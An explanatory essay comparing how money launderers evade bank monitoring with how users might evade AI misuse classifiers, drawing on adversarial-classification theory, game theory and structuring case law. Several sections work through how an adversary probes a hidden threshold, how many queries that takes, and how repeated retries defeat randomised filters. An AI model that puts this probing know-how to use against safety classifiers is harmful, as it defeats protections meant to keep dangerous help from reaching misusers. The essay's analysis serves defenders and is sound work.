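# How Money Launderers Learn to Evade Detection, and What It Means for AI Misuse Filters

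## How banks look for money laundering and how AI companies filter misuse

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds so that they seem to come from a lawful source. Much of the money has to pass through a bank or an exchange, so governments require those businesses to look for it. In the United States, this duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), banks meet it mainly by sending the government currency transaction reports (CTRs) on large cash transactions and suspicious activity reports (SARs) on activity that looks criminal.

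AI companies have a newer version of the same job. A small share of their users want help with something dangerous, such as making a weapon or breaking into a network, and the companies use automated filters to find those requests among the ordinary ones.

Any such detector has a decision boundary, the line between the cases it flags and those it lets pass. If the detector reduces each case to a single number, the boundary is a threshold. Engineers usually set the boundary using past cases, on the assumption that future ones will look similar. An adaptive adversary breaks that assumption by changing its behaviour in response to what the detector does. It may send a probe, an attempt made at least partly to learn how the detector responds. Whatever it can observe afterwards is feedback, whether that is a refusal, a frozen account or silence.

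### From a deposit to a report

When a customer deposits $8,500 in cash, the bank's software checks the deposit against its monitoring scenarios, which are rules that raise an alert when transactions meet set conditions. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, shared guidance from the US bank supervisors, gives typical examples. One scenario flags cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000. Another flags repeated smaller amounts, such as $3,000, that add up to about $30,000 over 15 days. The $8,500 deposit meets the first condition, so the software raises an alert.

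An alert starts a review, in which an analyst compares the deposit with the customer's business and usual activity. A deposit that is easily explained as a restaurant's weekend takings may have no obvious explanation when an office worker makes it every Tuesday. The analyst recommends whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), and a designated decision maker, or a committee at some banks, makes the final decision. The FFIEC calls that decision "an inherently subjective judgment". The threshold for most suspicious transactions is $5,000. At or above that amount, the bank must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money is criminal, that the customer designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose.

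This process is slow. The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. That period starts when someone reviews the activity and concludes that it is suspicious, rather than when the alert appears. If the activity continues, the bank can review it again after 90 days and file another report within 120 days of the last one.

Larger banks also run systems that compare an account with its own history or with similar customers. There is no single dollar threshold for launderers to discover, because the threshold varies by customer. But an account that has always behaved unusually can look ordinary when compared with its own history. The FFIEC gives the example of a cheque-cashing shop that deposits large sums of cash, when such shops normally withdraw them.

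In October 2025, supervisors stopped requiring banks to document decisions not to file a SAR, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, although many banks may continue to do so. The change saves analysts time, but it probably also leaves banks with fewer records of cases they reviewed and did not report. A bank would want those records if it suspected that customers were learning to keep their activity just short of what would lead to a report.

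### The published threshold

A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) for any cash transaction of "more than $10,000", even if there is no alert or suspicion, according to *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations. The bank files the same form for a restaurant and a drug trafficker, and both can look up the threshold beforehand.

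That threshold was still in place in late 2026, though Congress and the Treasury had both talked about raising it that year. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in January that a House committee had voted 30–24 for H.R. 1799, which would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The bill would also raise some SAR thresholds, including the $5,000 one to $10,000. The committee sent it to the full House on March 19, according to GovInfo's *Bank Secrecy Act*, an index of congressional business. In July the House passed a larger banking package that included two other bills by the same sponsor, but H.R. 1799 was not one of the two (Office of Rep. Barry Loudermilk, *‘Main Street Capital Access Act’ Passes House with Two Rep. Loudermilk-Sponsored Provisions*, 2026).

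The Treasury made no more progress. Its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, left the threshold out of the rule changes it proposed in 2026. FinCEN's director said in July that senior officials might still act (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds for both reports and might factor in how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

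The case for a higher reporting threshold rests mostly on the volume of reports. Two chairmen on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to FinCEN in June that banks and other firms had filed about 21.5 million CTRs in 2025. They cited a finding by Congress's audit office that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of CTRs.

In a few places the reporting threshold is already much lower. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a FinCEN order that requires money services businesses (which include money transmitters and currency exchangers) in parts of Texas and New Mexico to file CTRs on cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. FinCEN renewed the order in September, narrowing it from whole counties to particular zip codes, and it is in force until March 1, 2027. The order is also public, so a customer can find out where the lower threshold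 applies and go elsewhere. Moving to another place, bank or channel instead of trying to get past the detector is called displacement.

The more common response to a published reporting or alert threshold is structuring, also called smurfing, which means splitting a sum into smaller transactions to stay under it. Someone with $38,000 in cash might make four deposits of $9,500 on different days. In the United States, doing this to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR) is a crime even if the money came from a legal source.

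To catch structuring, banks use monitoring scenarios that look for cash amounts just below $10,000. The FFIEC warns that a filter that reacts only to daily cash above $10,000 would miss the pattern it is meant to find. But an amount just under $10,000 doesn't prove structuring, since plenty of shops take in $9,000 on a good day. A bank has to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) over structuring only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade a currency transaction report (CTR), according to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025). If Congress raised the threshold to $30,000, structuring would move up with it, and banks would have to reset their scenarios.

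Cryptocurrency gives launderers other methods, which serve more to hide the money's trail than to avoid thresholds. A mixer is a service or program that pools cryptocurrency from many users and pays it out to addresses they choose. This breaks the link between sender and receiver, which anyone could otherwise see on the blockchain, the public ledger of transactions. Chain-hopping is moving value from one blockchain or cryptocurrency to another. An investigator then has to match a payment leaving one ledger with a payment appearing on another, often in a different amount and currency.

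### What banks keep secret

A bank chooses its own alert thresholds, unlike the $10,000 CTR threshold. It does not publish them because a customer who knows a threshold can stay under it, as with the CTR threshold. The FFIEC therefore expects banks to restrict access to their monitoring systems and to have a senior compliance officer approve changes.

Banks' detection rules are only partly secret. Supervisors publish sample scenarios in their guidance, and software vendors sell the same standard filters to many banks, so an outsider can guess what kind of rule a bank uses without knowing the figures in it. Bank employees know more, and some at TD Bank took bribes from launderers.

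By law, a bank may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a SAR about it, and it must withhold any information that would reveal that a SAR exists. It also may not confirm that there is no SAR. If banks could reassure customers who had not been reported, the others could infer from a bank's silence that they had been. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the bank supervisors on September 2, gives the reasons for the ban. Disclosure could damage investigations by alerting suspects, make banks reluctant to report, and endanger the people who file.

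Under the same statement, a bank may still say a good deal. It may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions that worried it, and ask where the money came from. It may also decline a payment or close the account, and tell the customer that the reason could be suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. The agencies accept that someone who knows the filing rules might work out from this that a SAR exists, but they do not count the facts alone as disclosure.

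Banks had asked how to deal openly with honest customers caught up in cheque fraud when a suspicious activity report (SAR) might be on file. A person whose account closes without explanation has a fair complaint, but a launderer whose account closes gets the same letter. The ban on disclosing SARs therefore hides the report but leaves much of the bank's response visible. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open, however, and the customer then sees nothing unusual.

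### Misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is an automated system that checks requests to an AI model, or the model's outputs, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It is usually a machine-learning model itself, often smaller than the one it guards. Developers train it on examples of harmful and harmless text, and it then scores new text for a category such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The company chooses the score at which the classifier blocks text. This threshold works like a bank's, but it is based on the meaning of a passage instead of a dollar amount.

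Classifiers differ in what they read. An input classifier reads the user's request, often with the earlier conversation, because a question that looks harmless alone may be part of a harmful series. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. Some newer classifiers read the model's internal activity, which is the numbers it computes while producing an answer. To save money, a company may run a cheap check on everything and a more careful one only on what the first check flags.

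An input classifier can stop a request before the model begins to answer, and an output classifier can cut an answer off partway. Companies also scan traffic afterwards for patterns across many conversations, and may suspend accounts based on what they find. This later scanning is the part of the system most like a bank's monitoring.

The user typically sees a refusal, an error notice or an answer that breaks off. Some systems instead pass the request to a weaker model, as with certain requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Models are also trained to refuse harmful requests themselves, so a user often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or the classifier. Still, the user learns within seconds that this wording failed and can try another, whereas a bank customer may wait months and learn nothing.

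A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests, so it is much more useful to an attacker, who can find it once and reuse it.

### Why detectors leave room near the boundary

Nearly everyone that banks and AI companies check is innocent, so even a detector that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cases is bad, and a detector catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones. Out of 1,000,000 cases, it would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 bad ones and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones.

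- Correct alerts: 90% of 1,000 = 900
- False positives (legitimate cases flagged): 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- All alerts: 900 + 9,990 = 10,890
- Share of alerts that are right: 900 ÷ 10,890 = about 8%

Eleven out of twelve alerts flag someone who has done nothing wrong. To make half its alerts correct while catching the same share of bad cases, the detector could flag no more than about 1 in 1,110 legitimate cases.

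Real figures are harder to interpret. In their June letter, the chairmen on the House Financial Services Committee put SAR filings for 2025 at about 4.8 million and wrote that 4% of SARs lead to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The 4% figure, which comes from a 2018 study by a bank lobby, is consistent with a system that flags far more than anyone pursues, but it doesn't measure false positives. A report that prompts no inquiry may still describe a crime, and the figure covers only SARs, which analysts have already selected from a larger set of alerts.

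A second review by an analyst or a slower classifier helps. If it dismisses 95% of the false positives and keeps 95% of the correct alerts, about 1,350 alerts remain and 63% of them are correct. But it covers only the cases that the first stage flagged, so it can't catch the 100 bad cases that the first stage missed.

The operator could move the boundary to catch more of the bad cases. Suppose a looser setting catches 95% of them and flags 3% of the good ones. Alerts rise from 10,890 to 30,920, and only 50 of the additional 20,030 are bad cases, or about one in 400. For a bank, that means thousands more hours of analysts' time and many more shopkeepers answering questions about their takings. An AI company that made the change would refuse virology students and security engineers who had ordinary questions. Most operators would reasonably decide against it. As long as good and bad cases overlap,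 the operator will knowingly let some bad cases near the boundary through, because catching them would mean flagging too many good ones.

When people cannot see the boundary, the detector misses 50 of every 1,000 bad cases because they fall in the strip. But the 90% catch rate assumes that people don't choose where their cases fall. Suppose the people behind half of the 1,000 cases learn where the boundary is and move those cases into the strip. The detector now catches 90% of the remaining 500, or 450, so its true catch rate drops from 90% to 45%. Total alerts fall only about 4%, from 10,890 to 10,440, which an operator watching the daily count could easily mistake for normal variation.

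## What theory says about learning a hidden boundary

A hidden boundary is harder to learn when it takes more probes to find or when each probe uses more resources. Computer scientists have studied both factors since the early 2000s, starting with email spam, where filters were common and spammers adapted quickly.

### When the adversary already knows the boundary

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between two players. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones. The spammer gains when a message gets through but pays for every change made to it, because an altered message sells less. Starting from a message x, the spammer looks for the cheapest version x′ that the filter would pass, and makes the change only if

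W(x, x′) < ΔU

where W is the cost of the changes and ΔU is the gain from getting past the filter. A filter can therefore work even if evasion is possible, as long as evasion costs more than it earns.

The two players in this game know everything about each other, including how the filter scores a message. The filter was naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in ordinary mail, then adds up the scores. Dalvi and colleagues tested it on 2,412 ordinary messages and 481 spam messages. Before the spammer adapted, the filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each one, the filter missed all 481.

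The researchers then changed the filter to account for the spammer's tactics. For each incoming message, the new filter identified the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into it, and included their probabilities in its calculation. A message with just enough innocent words to pass became suspicious for that reason, much as a run of $9,500 deposits does at a bank. The new filter missed 93 spam messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before the spammer adapted. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms, the new filter missed 164, compared with 408 for ordinary naive Bayes.

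Those results come from a single round, in which the filter's owner correctly guessed the spammer's costs and method. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game repeatedly, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Innocent words that spammers used in one round became signs of spam in the next, so spammers dropped them. The filter then stopped treating those words as signs of spam, and they became useful to spammers again.

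### Finding a single threshold

A launderer starts without the knowledge that Dalvi and colleagues assumed their spammer had. Suppose a bank flags any cash deposit above a secret amount between $0 and $50,000, and a launderer wants to find that amount to within $500.

The fastest method is to halve the range of possible thresholds with each deposit. The launderer first deposits $25,000. If the bank flags it, the threshold is lower and the next deposit is $12,500. Otherwise, the next deposit is $37,500. Seven deposits narrow the range to about $390, and the bank flags about half of them.

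A more cautious launderer raises each deposit by $500 until the bank flags one. This draws only one flag but may take 100 deposits. A launderer who can tolerate two flags can compromise by taking large steps until the first flag, then returning to the last unflagged amount and taking small steps from there.

| Method | Most probes needed | Flags | Longest search if each answer takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
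| Halve the range | 7 | about half of the probes | 630 days |
| Accept up to three flags | 9 | 3 at most | 810 days |
| Accept up to two flags | 14 | 2 at most | 1,260 days |
| Climb in steps of $500 | 100 | 1 | 9,000 days, or about 25 years |

The last column assumes that the launderer waits for each answer before making the next deposit. A group with many accounts can save time by probing in parallel. Nine simultaneous deposits spaced $5,000 apart narrow the range to $5,000, and nine more narrow it to $500. The two rounds take 180 days and 18 deposits, and the bank flags nine of the deposits on average. Slow feedback therefore protects less well against a group that can lose accounts and keep operating.

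Silence is also hard to interpret. Suppose the bank visibly acts on only one in four of the deposits it flags. A launderer who starts with even odds that an amount is safe would need 11 deposits of that amount, all met with silence, to be 95% sure. Seven rounds of halving could then take 77 deposits. If the bank never visibly reacts, the launderer learns nothing from probing and has to guess from published guidance or pay an employee.

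The bank can also move the threshold during the search. If it does so once a year, a launderer who halves the range with each answer gets only four answers before the threshold moves, and the remaining range is $3,125 wide.

An AI company's filter responds within seconds, so seven rounds of halving would take less than a minute. But a depositor chooses the exact amount that the bank checks, while someone using an AI model chooses words and cannot set the classifier's score directly. Their search therefore has many dimensions instead of one.

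### Filters that weigh many features

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many probes an adversary needs against a filter that weighs many features at once. Their adversary can submit any case it likes and gets an immediate, truthful yes or no. It knows which features the filter might use, and it starts with one case that the filter flags and one that it passes. It also has an ideal case, such as the most persuasive sales pitch, and a cost for departing from it:

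a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here xᵢ* is the value of feature i in the ideal case, xᵢ is its value in the disguised case, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. The adversary wants a case that passes at close to the lowest possible cost. Lowd and Meek counted a search as efficient if the number of probes grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of features and the size of the problem's description.

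They began with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag the case if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features can take any numerical value, the search goes like this:

1. Start from the flagged case and change one feature at a time to match the passed case. At some point the answer flips, so the feature that has just changed must carry weight.
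2. Halve the range of that feature to find a case very close to the boundary.
3. From there, measure how far each other feature has to move before the answer flips. This gives the relative weights.
4. Go back to the ideal case and change only the feature that lowers the total most for its cost.

Lowd and Meek proved that this search comes within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost, using a polynomial number of probes.

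Features that are either present or absent, such as words in an email, are harder. Working out whether a given word can ever change the filter's answer is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Yet Lowd and Meek proved that, if every change counts equally, an adversary can still efficiently find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, even while most of the boundary remains unknown.

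The second method was tested on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. It failed at the first step in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the filter's classification. Among the remaining runs, the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the adversary tried. More than half of those runs found a disguise that needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum.

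At one query every five seconds, 9,000 queries take 12.5 hours and 261,000 take about 15 days. A program could send that many requests to an AI model, although the company could notice the repeated refusals and suspend the account. Nobody could make 9,000 test deposits without attracting attention. Lowd and Meek said that they designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse and that domain knowledge could greatly reduce the number of queries, so these figures are not a minimum.

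They left open what happens when the filter's answers are noisy, when the filter keeps changing, and when the adversary can only watch. A launderer usually faces some mix of these conditions.

Blaine Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to curved boundaries in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* and a longer 2012 article. Their results apply when the cases on one side of the boundary form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A monitoring system that passes everything within a set distance of a customer's usual behaviour has such a region. Nelson and colleagues proved that an adversary can find a disguise that requires nearly the smallest possible change, using a polynomial number of queries and again without reconstructing the boundary. The guarantee is strongest when the size of the change is measured by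 adding up the changes to each feature.

Large neural networks, including most misuse classifiers, need not have a convex region on either side of the boundary, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an adversary can search them efficiently. They may still be vulnerable, since an adversary may need only one weak spot.

### Setting a rule with evasion in mind

In all of this work on queries, the filter stays the same while the adversary searches. *Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, instead lets the filter's owner plan for evasion. The owner announces the rule first, and people then change their features if a favourable decision is worth the money or effort to them. The owner wants decisions that are correct for people's original features.

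Suppose a bank wants to flag customers who normally deposit more than $8,000 in cash a week, and each customer is willing to cut deposits by up to $2,000 to avoid a flag. If the bank announces a threshold of $8,000, it catches only customers who normally deposit more than $10,000. If it announces $6,000, it catches everyone who normally deposits more than $8,000, because they would have to cut deposits by more than $2,000 to avoid a flag. Banks use similar reasoning when they monitor for cash amounts just below $10,000.

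The lower threshold burdens honest customers. A shopkeeper who normally brings in $7,000 a week now has to hold back $1,000 of it to avoid a flag, and one who has never heard of the rule gets flagged.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for one family of costs, called separable costs. For costs in general, they showed that even finding a good approximation is NP-hard. Their approach doesn't depend on secrecy, but it requires the owner to know what evasion costs and everyone to respond in their own best interest. A bank has only a rough idea of what it costs a launderer to open another account, and an AI company probably knows even less about how much effort it takes someone to rewrite a request.

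### What probing costs a launderer

*Modeling the Money Launderer*, a 2015 paper by the economists Killian McCarthy, Peter van Santen and Ingo Fiedler, treats laundering as a service that criminals buy from a specialist. On that view, enforcement works partly by raising the specialist's costs and fees.

In the threshold search, a launderer who loses every deposit the bank flags would lose $87,500 on average by halving the range and about $25,000 by climbing. A launderer who charges clients 10% would have to move $875,000 to earn back the cost of halving. Someone with a single sum to launder would probably not bother searching, but a professional can spread the cost over many clients and use the result until the bank changes its threshold.

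Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, put this kind of launderer into a model with competing banks and a regulator. In each period, the launderer sees which accounts the regulator has frozen and chooses the next set of transactions to maximise

E[V(Gₜ₊₁)] − P(detected | Gₜ₊₁, Hₜ) · C − c(Gₜ₊₁, Gₜ)

Gₜ is the network of transactions in period t, and Hₜ is the record of frozen accounts. The first term is the money that the launderer expects to get through. The second is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty C, and the third is the cost of changing from the old pattern to the new one. The launderer estimates the threshold as

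τ̂ₜ = min { ŷₑ : e ∈ Hₜ }

which is the lowest risk score, ŷₑ, among the frozen accounts. If the regulator has frozen accounts with scores of 0.91, 0.74 and 0.58, the estimate is 0.58. As long as the threshold stays the same, each additional freeze can only leave the estimate where it is or bring it closer to the truth.

The model assumes the launderer knows more than a real one would, since a real launderer can see that an account has been frozen but not its score. Its results for a fixed threshold are therefore closer to a bad case for the defender than to a forecast.

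The "moral hazard" in the title concerns the banks. Each bank pays for its own investigations and may annoy customers by flagging them, while all banks benefit when one of them catches a launderer. Banks that share a detection model therefore have a reason to understate the risks they see. Ni and colleagues propose giving banks credit, such as reduced penalties, for risk scores that turn out to be accurate. When investigators confirm that a transaction was criminal, a bank's credit rises by

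Σₜ γ^(T−t) · Cₑ · [1 − (ŷₑ,ₜ − yₑ)²]

where T is the time of confirmation, Cₑ is the value at stake, yₑ is 1 for a criminal transaction, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A bank collects credit for each period before confirmation, so it earns more by giving an accurate warning early. The authors prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, if the credit is large enough and no single bank dominates the group.

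Their main result on launderers concerns regret, which is the loss a detection policy suffers beyond that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. For their scheme, regret over T periods is at most of the order of

√(T · A · log A) + δT(1 − γ)²

where A is the number of strategies open to the launderer and δ is the delay before the launderer responds to a freeze. Under a fixed threshold, regret grows at least in proportion to T, because a launderer who has learned the threshold can keep exploiting it.

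The contrast is smaller than it looks, because for any given γ below 1, the second term in the scheme's bound also grows in proportion to T, though a high γ makes it small. With a delay of two periods, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the multiplier on T from 0.5 to 0.02. The stated bound also gets worse as the delay gets longer, which seems backwards. The steps in the proof add up to T(1 − γ)², with the delay cancelling out, so the theorem doesn't show how much slow feedback helps.

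Ni and colleagues also argue that launderers do best by not adapting at all when γ is high enough. One step in the proof relies on 1 − γ^δ rising as γ rises, but it falls. A less formal argument remains. If a policy averages over a long history, no single period affects it much, so a launderer would have to keep up an expensive change for a long time to influence it.

In a simulation with synthetic bank transactions, a launderer facing a fixed threshold split transactions by a factor of 2.3 and cut their frequency to 65%. The detector's score on a standard 0-to-1 accuracy measure fell from 0.474 to 0.413 on the first test day. With γ at 0.9, the launderer hardly adapted and the score was 0.468. The test period was only two days and the cost of adapting was assumed, so the simulation can't show how long a real threshold would last.

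The "backfiring mandate" is about whether sharing helps when banks have no incentive to report honestly. Ni and colleagues prove that, under strong enough competition, voluntary sharing without credits can leave everyone worse off than no sharing. They assume, rather than derive, that competition makes reports less informative. In their simulation, compulsory sharing without credits reached 56.4% of the best possible outcome, slightly better than the 53.7% reached with no sharing. Sharing with credits reached 87.3%.

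Launderers in the model can also avoid the banks that share information. The share of money they send around the group is

λ = (pᴴ − p⁰) / (pᴴ − p⁰ + c)

where pᴴ is the chance of detection when both banks in a transfer belong to the group, p⁰ is the chance when neither does, and c is the extra cost of the detour. If the chances are 60% and 20%, a detour cost of 0.1 sends 80% of the money outside the group, and a cost of 0.4 sends half. Better detection inside the group increases this displacement unless the detour also gets more expensive.

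Freezing an account also ends the regulator's chance to learn from watching it. In another simulation by Ni and colleagues, freezing every suspicious account at once prevented 49.4% of the criminal value. Waiting to learn more from some accounts prevented 79.3%, although detecting a case took 2.1 days on average instead of 1.2. Waiting would also give launderers less feedback, but criminals may still be using the accounts left open.

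### Random thresholds

A bank can make the boundary harder to learn by moving it at random. Suppose it replaces a fixed threshold of $8,500 with one drawn at random each day between $7,000 and $10,000. A launderer who had found the fixed threshold could deposit $8,499 every time without being flagged. With the random threshold, the bank would flag that deposit on about half of all days.

If the launderer loses every flagged deposit, the best amount is now $7,000, the largest that always passes. An $8,000 deposit passes two days in three, so it moves only $5,333 on average. At $7,000 each, moving $1 million takes 143 deposits instead of 118.

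The bank could have achieved the same thing with a fixed threshold of $7,000, but it would have flagged more honest deposits. If honest deposits are spread evenly between $7,000 and $10,000, that threshold flags nearly all of them. The random threshold flags half, the same share as the old fixed threshold.

Randomness also has drawbacks. On one day in six, the bank lets through a $9,500 deposit that the old threshold would have caught, so it does worse against launderers who have learned nothing. A shopkeeper who deposits the same amount every week gets flagged in some weeks and not others, and the bank has to justify that to its supervisor. The launderer may also accept being flagged, rather than retreat to $7,000, if most flags have no consequences the launderer can feel.

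Game theory gives a general reason to randomise. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) point out that most earlier security games had a single equilibrium, in which the players choose at random among several strategies. A defender can calculate from that equilibrium how often to use each strategy. In their own model, the attacker's aim is not simply the opposite of the defender's. This is closer to money laundering, because a launderer wants to move money rather than harm the bank.

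Randomness can weaken a filter when users can easily retry. If a misuse filter makes a random decision each time and blocks a given request 80% of the time, someone who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. The company could tie the random choice to the account, so that repeating the request gives the same answer. But each account would then face a fixed boundary that its user could search for. What the user learns may not carry over to another account, so a group may still need more attempts.

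### Whether any fixed set of safeguards can stop everything

A stronger claim is that every filter can be bypassed, however hard the bypass is to find. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof first appeared in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026.

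Vassilev builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns the length of computer programs. Vassilev represents an AI system's safeguards as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.

He then takes a prompt x that the policy forbids and the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text, but only finitely many programs up to length n. So the statement must be true for some forbidden prompts.

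If the checker could prove, for some forbidden prompt, that no program shorter than n bits can output it, then a simple program could go through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, and output the first prompt for which a proof worked. That program needs a fixed amount of code plus enough space to store n, which is only about 20 bits when n is a million. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, but it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement for any forbidden prompt.

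The argument works as a result about program lengths, but it doesn't establish what NIST announced. The checker can't prove a statement about how short a program could produce the prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. Vassilev takes x from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. A filter that blocks everything is a counterexample, since it has one rule and no adversarial prompt gets past it. Nobody would want such a filter, but the theorem doesn't require the system to remain useful.

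Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a huge table could in principle list the right decision for each one. As he says, Earth doesn't have enough resources to test them all. But that is a practical obstacle, and establishing it would take an argument about the resources required.

His discussion of ambiguity is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on Gödel. He gives the example of a request to show how people break the encryption used by banks, which might come from a historian, a student or a thief. If they all use the same words, a filter that lets the student's request through will sometimes let the thief's through too. Banks face the same overlap between good and bad cases.

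The impossibility results in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) include a condition that Vassilev leaves out, that the defence must preserve the system's usefulness. But they cover only defences whose behaviour changes smoothly with the prompt. They do not cover combinations of defences, human review, or filters that jump from passing to blocking, so they probably don't apply to a classifier with a blocking threshold. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses mathematics similar to Vassilev's to show that no fixed verifier can certify every system behaviour that complies with a policy. A company that allowed only certified behaviour would therefore have to refuse some harmless behaviour, which would make the system less useful but would not let an attacker in.

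Even if every useful filter has a way past it, a company couldn't use the theorem to predict how long its own filter will last. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to get past a filter. The proof also puts no limit on how many attempts they would need, so it is consistent with a filter failing in an afternoon or lasting for decades.

In the NIST announcement, he recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks, update their safeguards continuously and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds, with the aim of making a new exploit cost more to find than attackers can afford. Dalvi and colleagues had a similar condition for spammers in 2004, but they could choose the costs in their experiment, whereas an AI company has to estimate what its attackers will spend.

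## Court records of how launderers found weak controls

A launderer can search for a detector's threshold by making one deposit at a time and watching the response, but this is slow and expensive, and few of the people in court records seem to have tried it. Some compared institutions and took their money to the most permissive one. Others bought inside knowledge or help from bank employees.

The oldest cases concern a threshold that nobody has to search for, the published $10,000 for cash reports.

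### How structuring became a crime

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 did not forbid customers to split their cash to avoid a report. Prosecutors instead charged people who did this under a general law against concealing facts from the government. One appeals court accepted this approach in 1983, in a case where the defendant had spent about $185,200 in cash on some 21 cashier's cheques (cheques that a bank issues and guarantees), each for less than $10,000. Other courts rejected it. In October 1986 Congress ended the disagreement with a new federal law, 31 U.S.C. 5324, which made such splitting, known as structuring, a crime in itself.

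The crime of structuring depends on the customer's purpose. A Senate committee gave the example of someone who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's cheques at different banks. That person breaks the law if the aim is to prevent a report, but not if they have another reason for buying two cheques. Splitting $2,000 into four parts is not structuring either, because no bank would have had to report the whole sum.

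Prosecutors therefore had to prove what a customer knew and intended. In *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered how much they had to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf had lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full debt without a report. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to visit nearby banks. Bank staff told him that they also had to report large cash transactions, so he and his wife went from bank to bank buying cheques for $9,500 each, and paid off $76,000 of the debt.

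The government did not claim that this cash came from crime. The jury convicted Ratzlaf because he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to get around it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 5–4. The law punished only people who broke it "willfully", which the majority took to mean that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that structuring is not always sinister, since a business owner might do it to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might do it for fear that a report would attract burglars. Justice Harry Blackmun warned in dissent that the ruling would make prosecution difficult or impossible in most cases.

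Blackmun was right about the immediate effect. According to *Structuring*, an entry in the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, investigators had generally not collected evidence on whether suspects knew that structuring was a crime. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted by juries asked the courts to reopen theirs. Congress removed the willfulness requirement from structuring cases on September 23, 1994, eight months after the decision. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that a customer acted to evade the report, which still requires showing that the customer knew banks file one.

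A structuring conviction is therefore good evidence that someone knew the reporting threshold, but weak evidence that people can find a secret one. Anyone can look up the $10,000 rule or, like Ratzlaf, hear about it from a casino.

The Ratzlafs did query some banks directly, by asking for two cheques, one for each of them. When staff told them that the bank would have to file a report, they cancelled. They had learned that dividing the purchase between husband and wife would not help, and they faced no consequences because staff told them before the transaction. Customers get no such warning or chance to withdraw when a bank uses monitoring scenarios.

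### How Da Ying Sze chose a bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to crimes that included conspiring to launder money. It agreed to pay $3.1 billion and to cap its US assets at $434 billion, according to American Banker's *Ex-TD employee pleads guilty to helping move $26M to Colombia*. As part of its plea, the bank accepted as true the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, one of the few public documents that give so much detail about both a detection system and the people who got past it.

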